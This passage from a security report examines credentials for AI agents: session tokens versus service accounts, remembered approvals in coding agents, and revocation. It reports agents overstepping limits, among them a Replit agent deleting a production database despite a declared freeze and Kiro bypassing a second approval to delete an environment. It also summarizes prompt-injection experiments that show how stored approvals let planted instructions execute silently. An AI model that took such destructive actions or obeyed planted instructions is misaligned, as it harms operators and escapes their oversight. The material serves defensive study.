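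Someone had issued the token for managing domains, the addresses of websites. It also allowed its holder to destroy production data, though nothing about its purpose suggested this. Wang and colleagues don't say how long the token had been valid or when it would have expired, but that hardly matters in this incident because the deletion took nine seconds. Even a token that expired after one minute would have lasted long enough.

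A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion. A session credential for the staging system alone would also have prevented it, provided that the agent could not reach the domain token. Otherwise, the agent's official permissions would have looked narrow while its effective authority stayed the same. Whether or not credentials were session-scoped, the company could have restored its database if deleting backups had required a credential that no agent could reach.

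An instruction is a poor substitute for such limits. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, although he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against other requests. Withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the production system during the freeze would have enforced the freeze whatever the agent decided.

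In another of their cases, the agent used a person's access instead of a token made for software. In December 2025, an engineer at AWS assigned Amazon's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. Production changes normally needed approvals from two people, but those permissions let Kiro bypass the second approval. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues take these details from a public incident database rather than from Amazon. They add that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that the review requirements became stricter only afterwards.

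Their account doesn't give the lifetime of Kiro's access, but a shorter one would have helped only if the access had happened to expire before the deletion. A session opened from the engineer's role with no session policy would have had all of the role's permissions, including whatever allowed changes without a second approval. A policy that let Kiro propose a fix but not delete an environment would have prevented the deletion. The company could also have given Kiro its own identity, so that its request counted as coming from a separate party and still needed a person's approval. Instead, the system treated Kiro as the engineer, who had permission to proceed.

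## Do remembered approvals make later attacks more likely to succeed?

Kiro could skip a second person's approval because it had the engineer's permissions. A coding agent can also skip approvals because its own user told it to stop asking. Such agents often work in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and ask before running a command outside it. Many also offer to remember the answer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that standing approvals for common, harmless commands help its coding agent, Codex, move quickly through ordinary work. But each remembered approval adds to what the agent can do without asking, and it generally stays until somebody deletes it. Approvals can therefore accumulate much as permissions do in a service account.

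Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had created a rule allowing some shell commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had broad rules. Of all active users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

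*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether approvals left over from earlier tasks help an attacker. In its main experiment, leftover approvals raised the success rate of prompt injection by up to 35.1 percentage points, but they made almost no difference for two models that rarely attempted the harmful action.

### What a rule remembers

The researchers read the source code of eight coding agents to see what each one stores when a user approves an action. They then changed one detail of an approved action at a time and checked whether the agent asked for approval again. Four of the eight turn an approval into a rule that can let later actions through. The table shows roughly what happens if the user permanently approves the command `python3 runner.py`.

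| Agent | What it stores | What can then run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name, `shell` | Any shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name, `python3` | Any `python3` command |
| Codex | The command's opening words, such as `python3 runner.py` | Any command that starts with those words, in any project |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command, in the same project |

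Codex may also store a shorter prefix, such as `python3` alone, which makes its rule as broad as Gemini CLI's. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex writes a newly allowed command to a user-level rather than project-level file, so that future runs can skip the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the stored rule keeps the opening words of the command but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

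A stored rule can also change what a command can do. In a test with temporary files, Codex's sandbox blocked a harmless write outside the workspace, but the same write succeeded in the mode Codex selects after a stored rule matches. The researchers tested these steps separately, not as one continuous attack. They reported the problem to the vendor before publishing.

The other four agents don't build up reusable approvals this way. Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps approvals within a single conversation, and Aider stores only refusals.

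### How quickly approvals add up

To compare the four agents that do, Zhang and colleagues took harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and built up the approvals that each agent would have stored after completing h of them. They then checked those approvals against actions from other tasks. Their measure, conditional history exposure, is

CHE(h) = P(action runs silently after h tasks | action needs approval in a fresh state)

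A fresh state has no approvals from earlier tasks. If an agent would ask for approval of 100 actions in a fresh state but only 60 of them after ten tasks, the exposure after ten tasks is 0.40. Actions that never needed approval don't count.

Goose reached 1.00 after a single task because one approved shell command covers all later ones. Gemini CLI rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex and OpenCode grew slowly, to only 0.12 and 0.11 after 64 tasks. These two are close even though Codex matches the start of a command and OpenCode matches all of it. A broader rule adds exposure only if later work includes commands that the narrower rule would have missed, which seldom happened in these tasks.

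A high score is partly good, since the actions came from ordinary tasks. Goose's 1.00 means that its user never has to answer another prompt of this kind, which is the purpose of remembered approvals. The measure also counts every action equally, so permission to list files without asking raises the score as much as permission to delete them. A different experiment tested whether the extra freedom helps an attacker.

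### Attempts, silent execution and effect

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 508 cases from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Sharma, Lin and colleagues also used to test Ajar. Each case pairs a user's task in banking, Slack, travel or office work with a planted instruction to do something harmful. The researchers wrapped the tools in a software layer. This layer allowed any operation that the current task or an earlier one needed, and withheld every other action that would change something. Each approval covered a whole tool, as in Goose.

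The researchers fixed each history of harmless tasks before checking whether its approvals covered the harmful action. Any overlap between past approvals and the later attack was therefore incidental, as it might be for someone who had used the agent for a while. Longer histories contained the shorter ones, so the list of approved operations could only grow with length.

An attack succeeds only if three things happen, and the experiment measured each separately:

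attack success = P(attempt) × P(silent execution | attempt) × P(harmful effect | silent execution)

The attack success rate is the product of three rates: how often the model tries the harmful action, how often stored approvals let that action through, and how often the allowed action achieves the attacker's goal. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, this is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 0.279.

| Model | Attempts, fresh state | Attempts, after 64 tasks | Silent execution, after 64 | Harmful effect, after 64 | Attack success, after 64 |
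|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90.3% | 47.6% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 36.2% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 15.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Attempts did not rise systematically as approvals accumulated, which makes sense because the model never sees the list of approvals and can learn about it only when an action goes through or fails. Gemini's attempts fell by almost half, yet it ended with the highest attack success. Zhang and colleagues note that a blocked action may redirect the rest of a run, and they don't treat the fall as evidence that a longer history makes the model more cautious.

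The increase comes from silent execution. In a fresh state, no attempts executed silently for any model. For GPT-4.1, the share that did rose to 17.3% after one earlier task, 47.5% after four and 85.7% after 16. After 64 tasks, it was at least 98.2% for all six models, though Claude's 100% is based on one attempt and Llama's rate on only about a dozen. Attacks on those two models rarely got far enough for the accumulated approvals to matter.

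No attacks succeeded in the fresh state because the harmful action was always outside the current task, and the layer was designed to withhold such actions rather than ask a person, who might have approved them out of habit. The 35.1-point increase for Gemini (95% confidence interval 30.6 to 39.5) is therefore measured against a baseline equivalent to a user who always refuses. With a less careful user, some attacks would also succeed in the fresh state, and the increase would be smaller.

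The results also depend on the models and the attack. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and Llama 3.3 from 2024, DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off, and every case used the same template for the planted instruction. Other models or attacks could greatly change the number of attempts, but the second factor would behave much the same because ordinary software decides whether a stored approval matches.

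### Narrower rules

If approving a whole tool lets too much through, an obvious remedy is to store a narrower approval. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the same 64-task histories under several other rules. The ranges below cover the four models for which approvals had made a clear difference.

| What the agent may do without asking | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Use any tool approved before | 11.4–35.1% |
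| Use it within the same scope, such as for recipients at the same email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| Use it on exactly the same resource, such as the same recipient | 1.2–3.9% |
| Follow a policy that Progent generates for the current task | 0–0.9% |
| Do only what the current task needs, as under PAuth | 0% |

Exact matching removed most of the added risk but not all of it. Suppose a user once approved a message to a particular Slack channel. A planted instruction in a later task can lead the agent to post something harmful there, and the stored approval will match because the operation and channel are the same and the rule doesn't record what the first message was for.

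Progent and PAuth did better because they base permissions on the current task instead of past approvals. PAuth was certain to score zero on attack success because the harmful action was never part of the current task. The tested version of PAuth included only its limit on tasks, not its checks on where values come from, and it permits exactly what an agent with no memory of earlier approvals would permit. The user therefore has to consent again when the next task needs the same action, which remembered approvals would avoid. The comparison measured only attack success, not how many extra prompts each narrower rule would cause.

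### Tests on working agents

The AgentDojo software simulated how approvals accumulate. Zhang and colleagues also tested three real agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using the agents' own approval systems on 55 cases based on Terminal-Bench tasks. In each case the approved action stayed the same, but something it depended on had changed since the approval, so the action now had an extra effect. This effect was harmless, typically creating a marker file in an isolated container. Each agent ran each case five times from a fresh state and five times with approvals from earlier work.

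The earlier approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average, with larger increases for agents with broader rules. Approvals made a difference in four of the five types of case for Goose and three for Gemini CLI, but had only a limited effect for Codex. In the two largest types, which made up 41 of the 55 cases, the increase reached 46 points. The largest increases were in cases where a file's contents had changed: 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. There were only two such cases, so these figures are weak evidence about the type in general.

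In the Goose case that the paper describes in most detail, the agent asked for approval once or twice in each of the five fresh runs. The experiment's software refused the requests, and no marker appeared. In the five runs with a stored approval for the shell tool, the agent never asked, and the marker appeared every time.

The 24.9-point figure doesn't measure how often ordinary use leaves an agent exposed. The researchers kept only cases in which a change of context demonstrably altered the action's effect, and they deliberately obtained the relevant approvals, whereas the AgentDojo histories were not designed around the later attack. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar risk in Codex and Claude Code. When the experiment assumed that the user had approved an overly broad rule, 47 of 58 eligible cases reached a harmful goal without a new prompt.

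### What a stored approval leaves out

Zhang and colleagues say that stored consent is "lossily compiled". A person approves an action in a particular situation and for a particular reason, but the agent turns the approval into a rule that keeps only part of what the person knew. The rule can later match an action whose meaning has changed. Finer matching helps because it keeps more of the action's description, but even a rule that stores the exact command leaves out the contents of the script being run and the purpose of running it.

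OpenAI's example rules for Codex include a field for a written justification, such as allowing read-only inspection of proposed code changes. This would help an administrator later decide whether to keep the rule. Codex still applies the rule by comparing the opening words of a command with those in the rule.

Research on phones suggests that the lost context matters to many people. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues asked 131 Android users on their phones, over about a month, whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to data. For the median user, the first answer about an app and a type of data matched about 84% of the later ones. Among the 47% of users whose answers varied with the circumstances, the median was only about 64%.

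Adding one piece of context, whether the app was on the screen or in the background, left accuracy for those users at about 64%. A statistical model that also drew on each person's past answers in similar situations raised it to about 75%. Location requests on a phone are very different from shell commands, but the result suggests that adding one more field to an approval rule may not capture what the user meant.

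Zhang and colleagues propose storing the facts that gave the approved action its meaning, checking them before each reuse of the approval, and asking the user to approve again if any have changed. For example, an agent could record which version of a script the user approved. Zhang and colleagues leave open which facts an agent would have to store across many kinds of tools.

Users could also delete rules that no longer fit, if the agent lets them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents it examined generally did better, but not always. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a new session starts without the folder permissions of earlier ones, but an old session keeps its permissions when reopened. The paper's tests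 in May and June 2026 found no way to revoke such a permission permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

### From approval rules to service accounts

None of these experiments involved a cloud service account, so applying their results to one is an inference. An approval rule determines whether an agent must ask its user before acting, while an account's permissions determine whether the receiving system accepts the request. A command that a rule lets through will still fail if the account lacks permission. The two are similar in that neither has to expire, so both can outlast the job that justified them.

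The AgentDojo result carries over fairly well, because the software in that experiment behaved much like an account's permission list. At every stage, the agent could use

operations the current task needs ∪ operations earlier tasks needed

The invoice agent's account grew in the same way, and by the fourth quarter it holds two leftover permissions. If a planted instruction leads the agent to draft a payment, the accounting system will accept the request because the account still has the permission it was given for a job that ended in September. With a session credential that omitted `payment.draft`, the system would refuse. The experiment's assumption that an unapproved action never runs also fits service accounts better than approval prompts, because the system rejects any request the account lacks permission for, and nobody is available to approve it during the agent's nine o'clock run.

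On this reading, a session credential reduces only the second factor in the formula. The company could reduce the first by choosing a model that seldom follows planted instructions. Such a model can keep attack success near zero even with 64 tasks' worth of approvals, as Claude and Llama did, at least against one fixed style of attack.

The growth rate in the AgentDojo histories doesn't apply to an agent that matches invoices every morning. Those histories mixed different tasks, many of which added new operations, whereas 64 mornings of matching invoices would add none. The experiment let the agent read freely in every condition, so it can't show how much danger comes from stale read permissions such as `supplier.read`.

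The live tests are harder to apply here because they depended on changes to files and settings around a coding agent. Still, what an account's permission allows an agent to do can also change after it is granted. Suppose marking an invoice as matched only updated a record when the company granted `ledger.write`, and the company connected the payment program a month later. The permission still covers the same operation on the same records, but the agent can now use it to move money. A new credential issued each morning with `ledger.write` in its scope would have the same problem unless someone reconsidered the policy when the payment program went live.

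## How much risk comes from a credential's lifetime, and how much from its scope?

The company's session credentials can differ from its service account in both lifetime and scope. Early expiry helps mainly when time passes between an attacker getting a credential and using it. Narrow scope helps whenever someone tries to make the agent do something its task doesn't need, however quickly they act.

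The table compares the service account and its five permissions with a one-hour credential that permits only `mail.read` and `ledger.write`.

| Threat | Service account | Session credential | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the credential and uses it later | The copy works until someone revokes it | The copy has probably expired | Lifetime; scope limits the damage if the copy still works |
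| An outsider hijacks the agent while it works | The outsider can use all five permissions | The outsider can use two | Scope, because the credential is valid at that moment |
| The agent makes an honest mistake | The mistake can involve any of the five | The mistake can involve only the two | Scope, for the same reason |
| Everyone forgets the agent | Its access stays open | Its access ends, unless something keeps starting new sessions | Lifetime, if renewal requires someone who still wants the agent |
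| Nobody can tell who took an action | The log names an account that several agents may share | The log can name a single run, if the credential identifies it | The identity in the credential, rather than its lifetime or scope |

Security researchers also list lifetime and scope as separate weaknesses in the protocols that agents use to communicate. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) criticizes A2A, a protocol introduced by Google, on both counts. A2A sets no strict expiry for sensitive operations, so an attacker can store and reuse a leaked token, and its coarse scopes give that attacker more access. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A with CORAL and ACP. It finds that CORAL, whose tokens last 24 hours by default, has the most mature limits on lifetime. ACP has the strongest scoping, with tokens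 for specific operations, but makes short lifetimes optional.

### Theft with a delay

A simple model shows how much lifetime matters in a theft. Suppose a thief copies a token the moment it is issued and tries it after a random delay. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, the chance that the token still works is

P(token works) = 1 − e^(−L/m)

where L is the token's lifetime, m is the average delay, and e is about 2.718. With an average delay of 24 hours, a one-hour token still works in about 4% of cases, an eight-hour token in about 28%, and a 90-day key in nearly all.

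These figures are illustrative. The 24 hours is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Average delay | One-hour token | Eight-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 hours | 28% | 93% | Nearly 100% |
| 24 hours | 4% | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 days | 1% | 11% | Nearly 100% |

Real delays between a leak and an attacker's first use of the key cover this whole range. Clutch Security deliberately leaked AWS keys in different places to see how soon attackers would use them. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and keys from Pastebin and the Python Package Index within hours. They took one to five days to use keys from GitLab, Reddit and Stack Overflow. Nobody used the keys in private GitHub snippets.

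ai.rud.is (2026) describes a machine that picked up a decoy AWS credential on 3 September and tried it on Amazon's AI service ten seconds later. An attempt from another continent, on another day, had shown the same ten-second gap. A token that expired after an hour would have given little protection against this collector.

Other stolen credentials change hands before being used, so those with short lifetimes are more likely to expire first. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that criminals who collect logins in bulk give some away to attract subscribers. One such batch, released on 2 August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers. It still contained thousands of valid session tokens, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Session tokens keep people logged in to websites, and despite their name, they evidently don't always expire quickly.

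In the model, the thief copies the token just after issue, which is the worst moment. If the thief copies it at a random point in its life, the chances with a 24-hour average delay fall to about 2%, 15% and 99%. But the model covers only a single theft, so it leaves out refresh tokens like those stolen from Drift.

A credential's lifetime also limits how long a thief can keep using it. Under the original assumptions, a thief whose one-hour token still works has about 30 minutes left on average, compared with about four hours for an eight-hour token and about 89 days for a 90-day key. Keys may stay usable even longer, because many companies don't replace them on schedule. SC Media reports a survey by the training organization SANS in which 92% of firms failed to change software credentials every 90 days, often for fear of causing outages. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026)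 reports that more than 64% of leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026.

Shorter lifetimes always look better in the model, but it leaves out their drawbacks. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may expire mid-job, and the agent may then get a new one without anyone checking what the job was for. Users who tire of frequent authorization requests can also end up granting broad approvals that are remembered for later requests.

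### Hijack without a delay

When an attacker hijacks a running agent, the agent already holds a token and can use it immediately, so even a short-lived token is enough. The most constrained attacker that Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* can only plant text where an agent will find it, but they consider this attacker highly realistic. Early expiry can interrupt a long hijack, but it can't prevent the first harmful action.

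*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested how much scope helps in this situation. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize `report.txt` without changing any files. The agent requests the file, which contains a planted instruction to delete it. The test software records the agent's next request, restores the simulated service to its earlier state, and submits the same request under each type of credential.

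Reusing the request is necessary because a language model may respond differently each time. If each credential got its own run, the model might try to delete the file in one run and only read it in the other. Any difference in outcome could then come from the model's choice rather than the credential.

Every credential was signed, named the service and task it was for, and had an expiry time. The broad token put no limit on actions or resources, while the scoped token allowed only those the task needed, so comparing the two isolates the effect of scope. The broad token had a lifetime like a session credential's, but its access was like that of a service account with excessive permissions.

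The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, email and payments, and five small models attempted each scenario ten times. The last column below leaves out malformed responses and runs in which the model never saw the planted text.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with the scoped token | Harmful actions with the broad token, as a share of valid decisions |
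|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 | 8.9% |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to the token's scope, such as a request for a calendar that didn't exist.

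Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero is the expected result when a service correctly enforces a scope. The models were equally compromised under either token, but the consequences differed. Tying the token to a private key, as DPoP does, showed no added benefit over scope in this test, which is expected when the agent itself is hijacked.

The scoped token didn't block any request that a task allowed, but Hagverdiyev had supplied the correct scope for each task in advance, and a company couldn't count on having that. The experiment also didn't check the agents' final answers. After a refusal, each model got one more decision, and between 54% and 100% of these decisions counted as safe, depending on the model and the type of scoped credential. Stopping also counted as safe, so these figures don't show how much useful work the agents finished.

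A smaller test used six banking and calendar tasks from AgentDojo with Llama 3.2 3B. AgentDojo's scoring counted successful attacks in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and none of 24 with the scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs. It never reached the planted text in several runs, including seven with the scoped token, so those seven don't show whether narrower scope prevents attacks.

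The choice of models limits the results even more. Hagverdiyev also ran the scenarios on two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Neither made a request outside its task in any valid response after seeing a planted instruction (253 for Luna and 234 for Muse), so a scoped token had nothing to block. The planted instructions were simple, and a cleverer attack might have succeeded, but the range of 8.9% to 37.8% can't be used to estimate the risk from current commercial models.

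A hijack can also turn into a theft if the hidden instruction gets the agent to reveal its token. Lifetime then matters again, because the attacker has a copy that he may use later. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 81% of respondents in the Aembit survey thought manipulating an agent's prompt could expose credentials.

### When the task needs the permission

Narrowing a credential's scope can remove only the permissions a task doesn't need, and the rest can still go stale during the session, as Yu and colleagues showed. The invoice agent's morning run doesn't need `payment.draft`, but it does need `ledger.write`, which an attacker can use to mark a false invoice as matched so that the payment program pays it. The next table gives the chance that each credential allows either action, assuming the thief's average delay is 24 hours and a hijacked agent does what the attacker asks. Like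 the theft model, the table is only an illustration.

| Credential | Thief drafts a payment | Hijacked agent drafts a payment | Thief marks a false invoice as matched | Hijacked agent marks a false invoice as matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key, five permissions | Nearly 100% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| One-hour token, five permissions | 4% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| 90-day key, two permissions | 0% | 0% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
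| One-hour token, two permissions | 0% | 0% | 4% | 100% |

Narrowing the scope alone would protect the company from false payment drafts by either attacker. Shortening the lifetime alone would protect it only from the thief, but that protection would also cover `ledger.write`, which the scope has to include. Neither change stops a hijacked agent from marking a false invoice as matched. The company would need a different control for that, such as software that checks the invoice against the purchase order and doesn't read instructions from suppliers.

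The attacker may not need to hijack the agent. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that supply false data, such as a wrong value for a payment, instead of instructions. An agent that processes an invoice with a false amount stays within its task and uses a valid, narrow token.

### Mistakes

A short lifetime also gives little protection against honest mistakes, since the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. Two of the harmful actions that Hagverdiyev recorded happened without an attacker's influence. Llama 3.2 took one before it had seen the planted text and the other in a control run with no planted text. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but both requests fell outside the task, so a correctly scoped token would not have allowed them.

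A scope can also fail to prevent mistakes within the task. In an earlier pilot, Hagverdiyev saw an agent make the same legitimate payment twice. The scope allowed that payment and did not limit how many times the agent could make it. *Always-On Agents* describes one way this can happen. If an agent crashes and restarts from a saved point, it may phrase its last request slightly differently, and the receiving service may treat it as a new one. Surapani and colleagues list credentials with a set number of uses among the possible defences, and such a credential could prevent the second payment. A shorter lifetime would prevent it only if the token expired between the two payments.

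### Forgotten agents

Expiry is most useful when nobody is monitoring the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that short-lived credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after it loses contact with whatever controls it. Some systems renew a credential only while they receive a regular signal, or heartbeat, from the controlling program. If that program fails, the credential expires and the agent loses access without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

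But an automatic signal doesn't prove that anyone still wants the work done. Suppose the finance team moves to new accounting software and leaves the nine o'clock job running. The issuer will give the invoice agent a fresh token every morning, so the agent will keep its mailbox access. To prevent this, the company would have to set an end date for the job or its policy, so that a person eventually has to decide whether to renew it.

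Long-lived keys can keep working for years when nobody removes them. On 10 August 2026, researchers at Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public since August 2022. Their report, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, says that 88% still worked. Among the 2,903 working keys whose creation date the researchers could read, the median age was about five years, and only 13.7% of their owners had created a newer key. In 12% of the active user accounts the researchers tried to examine, AWS had detected the leak and restricted the key, but nobody had removed it.

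Of the 817 working keys that the researchers linked to businesses, 768 also gave full control of the company's AWS account. That proportion is probably too high, because the researchers identified some owners from contact details accessible only with a key that has broad permissions. Most accounts behind the leaked keys were probably unimportant, since median spending in July was three cents, and the keys weren't specifically for AI agents. Still, they show that a thief can benefit from both a long lifetime and a broad scope in the same credential.

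### Actions without a name

Shortening a credential's lifetime doesn't reveal who used it. If the expenses agent and the invoice agent both get one-hour tokens for their shared account, the log still won't show which of them acted. If the invoice agent instead has a permanent key that no other program uses, the log will identify the agent, but not the run or the clerk who requested it.

Session credentials make better records possible because the issuer can identify the agent, the user and the run in each credential. The receiving system then has to save those details with every action. Even a complete record would show which run changed a supplier's bank details but not whether a hidden instruction or an honest mistake caused the change.

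### Comparing incident rates

The best evidence would come from companies that use different credentials for similar agents. *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026) offers the nearest available comparison. A research firm interviewed 205 infrastructure and security leaders by telephone in December 2025 for Teleport, which sells an alternative to static credentials such as passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens.

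| Group | Organizations with a known or suspected AI-related incident |
|---|---|
| High reliance on static credentials | 67% |
| Low reliance on static credentials | 47% |
| AI systems with more access than they need | 76% |
| AI systems with only the access they need | 17% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* gives the same rates. The gap is 20 percentage points for static credentials and 59 for excess access, so scope seems to matter more than lifetime.

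Teleport's survey can't support that conclusion. It compares one factor at a time, and Teleport says static credentials lead to excess access, so the two comparisons may partly describe the same companies. To separate the effect of lifetime from that of scope, Teleport would have to report incident rates for all four combinations of static or short-lived credentials with broad or narrow access.

The groups are also small. If the last group was the 30% of organizations that didn't report excess access, its 17% represents about ten organizations. For static credentials, a rough calculation that treats the sample as random puts the true gap between about 6 and 34 points. "Incident" is also a loose term, since 24% of all respondents only suspected one. The survey doesn't establish that a credential played a part in any of the incidents.

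Other differences between companies could explain much of the gap. Incident rates ranged from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, and Teleport suggests that financial firms are further along in adopting AI. A company with more agents has more chances for something to go wrong, and it may also have more static credentials. Organizations that were confident in their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. The evidence against static credentials is the same kind of correlation, and few people would conclude from this one that confidence causes incidents.

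The incident may also come first. A company may discover how many static keys it has while investigating, which would widen the gap, or it may switch to short-lived credentials in response, which would narrow the gap.

Comparing incidents at firms that do and don't take a security precaution can be badly misleading. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises*, Gandal, Riordan and colleagues (2022) studied 993 firms and four basic precautions: strong passwords, regular updates, multiple backups and malware detection. Firms that took all four reported more incidents, because many had adopted them after an attack.

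To correct for this, the researchers used data on whether each firm had fully implemented national security guidance published in 2017. Firms had probably acted on that guidance before the year the survey counted incidents. This correction reversed the result. For large firms outside high-risk industries and with little internet presence, the precautions reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 69% to 21%. The correction assumes that following the guidance reduced incidents only through those precautions. The data passed a statistical test of that assumption, though a firm careful enough to follow the guidance may also have protected itself in other ways.

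Woods and Böhme's *SoK* found the same problem in research on cyber risk more generally. In simple statistics, higher security spending can appear to go with more break-ins unless researchers adjust for each organization's exposure and the level of threat it faces. Teleport's survey doesn't make this adjustment.

It would also be hard to find companies to compare. In Akeyless' *2026 AI Agent Identity Security Survey* (2026), every organization surveyed used some persistent credentials for its agents, and only 45% used any short-lived ones. Labels such as "high reliance" therefore describe a mixture. Baron reports that only 22% of respondents to the Aembit survey said they apply their access rules to agents very consistently, so a company's stated policy may not match what a particular agent holds.

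A large company could learn more by randomly assigning similar agents to four kinds of credential, with short or long lifetimes and broad or narrow scopes. It could then count the harmful actions each kind allowed and the legitimate ones it blocked. Agents' mistakes might be frequent enough to compare within months, but credential thefts are probably too rare for one company to measure this way.

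## What survives when the session ends?

When an invoice agent's token expires, the accounting system rejects any further calls that use it, but the agent's authority may continue. Its runtime can request another token, work the agent started may still be running elsewhere, and the agent may have saved something that its next session will read.

### The right to get another token

Short-lived tokens have to come from something longer-lived, which need not end when the session does. For an application that a user has connected, this may be a refresh token, like those stolen from Drift. On AWS it may be a standing permission to assume a role, and with SPIFFE it may be an identity that the issuer accepts whenever the program starts.

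A role that keeps growing passes its new permissions to every session opened without a session policy. Suppose nobody removes `payment.draft` from the invoice agent's role after September. From October to December, the leftover permission is usable for very different lengths of time under the two arrangements:

- Service account: 92 days × 24 hours = 2,208 hours
- One-hour sessions: 92 mornings × 1 hour = 92 hours

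Session-scoped credentials cut the time the agent holds the permission by about 96%, to 92 hours. But the agent reads all its mail during those hours, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can still make it use the permission.

A lasting right to get tokens does give the company a single place to cut off access. One option in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) is to issue tokens that last about five minutes, so agents must keep refreshing them. If the company withdraws the right, the next refresh fails and the agent loses access within about five minutes, but only if the issuer checks the right at every refresh. When agents pass authority to other agents, each token in the same proposal refers to its parent token, and the receiving service checks every token up the chain. The company can then cut off one sub-agent and every agent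 below it, though longer chains take longer to check.

### Work that carries on

An agent can also leave behind work that no longer depends on its token. The invoice agent might do this in several ways, depending on what the company's systems allow.

| Left behind | How the invoice agent might create it | Why the token's expiry doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | It sets up a weekly reminder to suppliers | The scheduler runs the job with its own access |
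| Queued message | It marks an invoice as matched, which puts a payment in a queue | The payment program pays with its own access |
| Webhook (an address that a service calls when something happens) | It asks the mail system to alert a script about each new invoice | The mail system keeps calling until someone removes the address |
| New credential | It creates an access key for the auditors' software | The key has its own expiry date, or none |
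| Sub-agent | It asks a second agent to check suppliers' statements | The second agent has its own token |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) describes a cancelled task that still takes effect. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token that started it and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program on another computer can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

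All three signs that the task has ended are accurate, but each covers less than the company needs to know. The reply to the cancellation means only that some system accepted the request or tried to carry it out. The exit means that one process stopped, and the revocation means that one token no longer works. Suppose the invoice agent marks a false invoice as matched at 9:40, and a clerk notices at 9:45, stops the run and revokes the token. Unless someone also removes the payment from the queue, the payment program may still pay the bill at noon.

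The company could shut down everything the agent had started, but that would also stop the worker's legitimate jobs under grant B. *VERA* (2026) addresses this problem for sub-agents that receive authority from several agents at once. Existing methods can revoke a token or a certificate, but they don't revoke one of those delegations while leaving the others in place.

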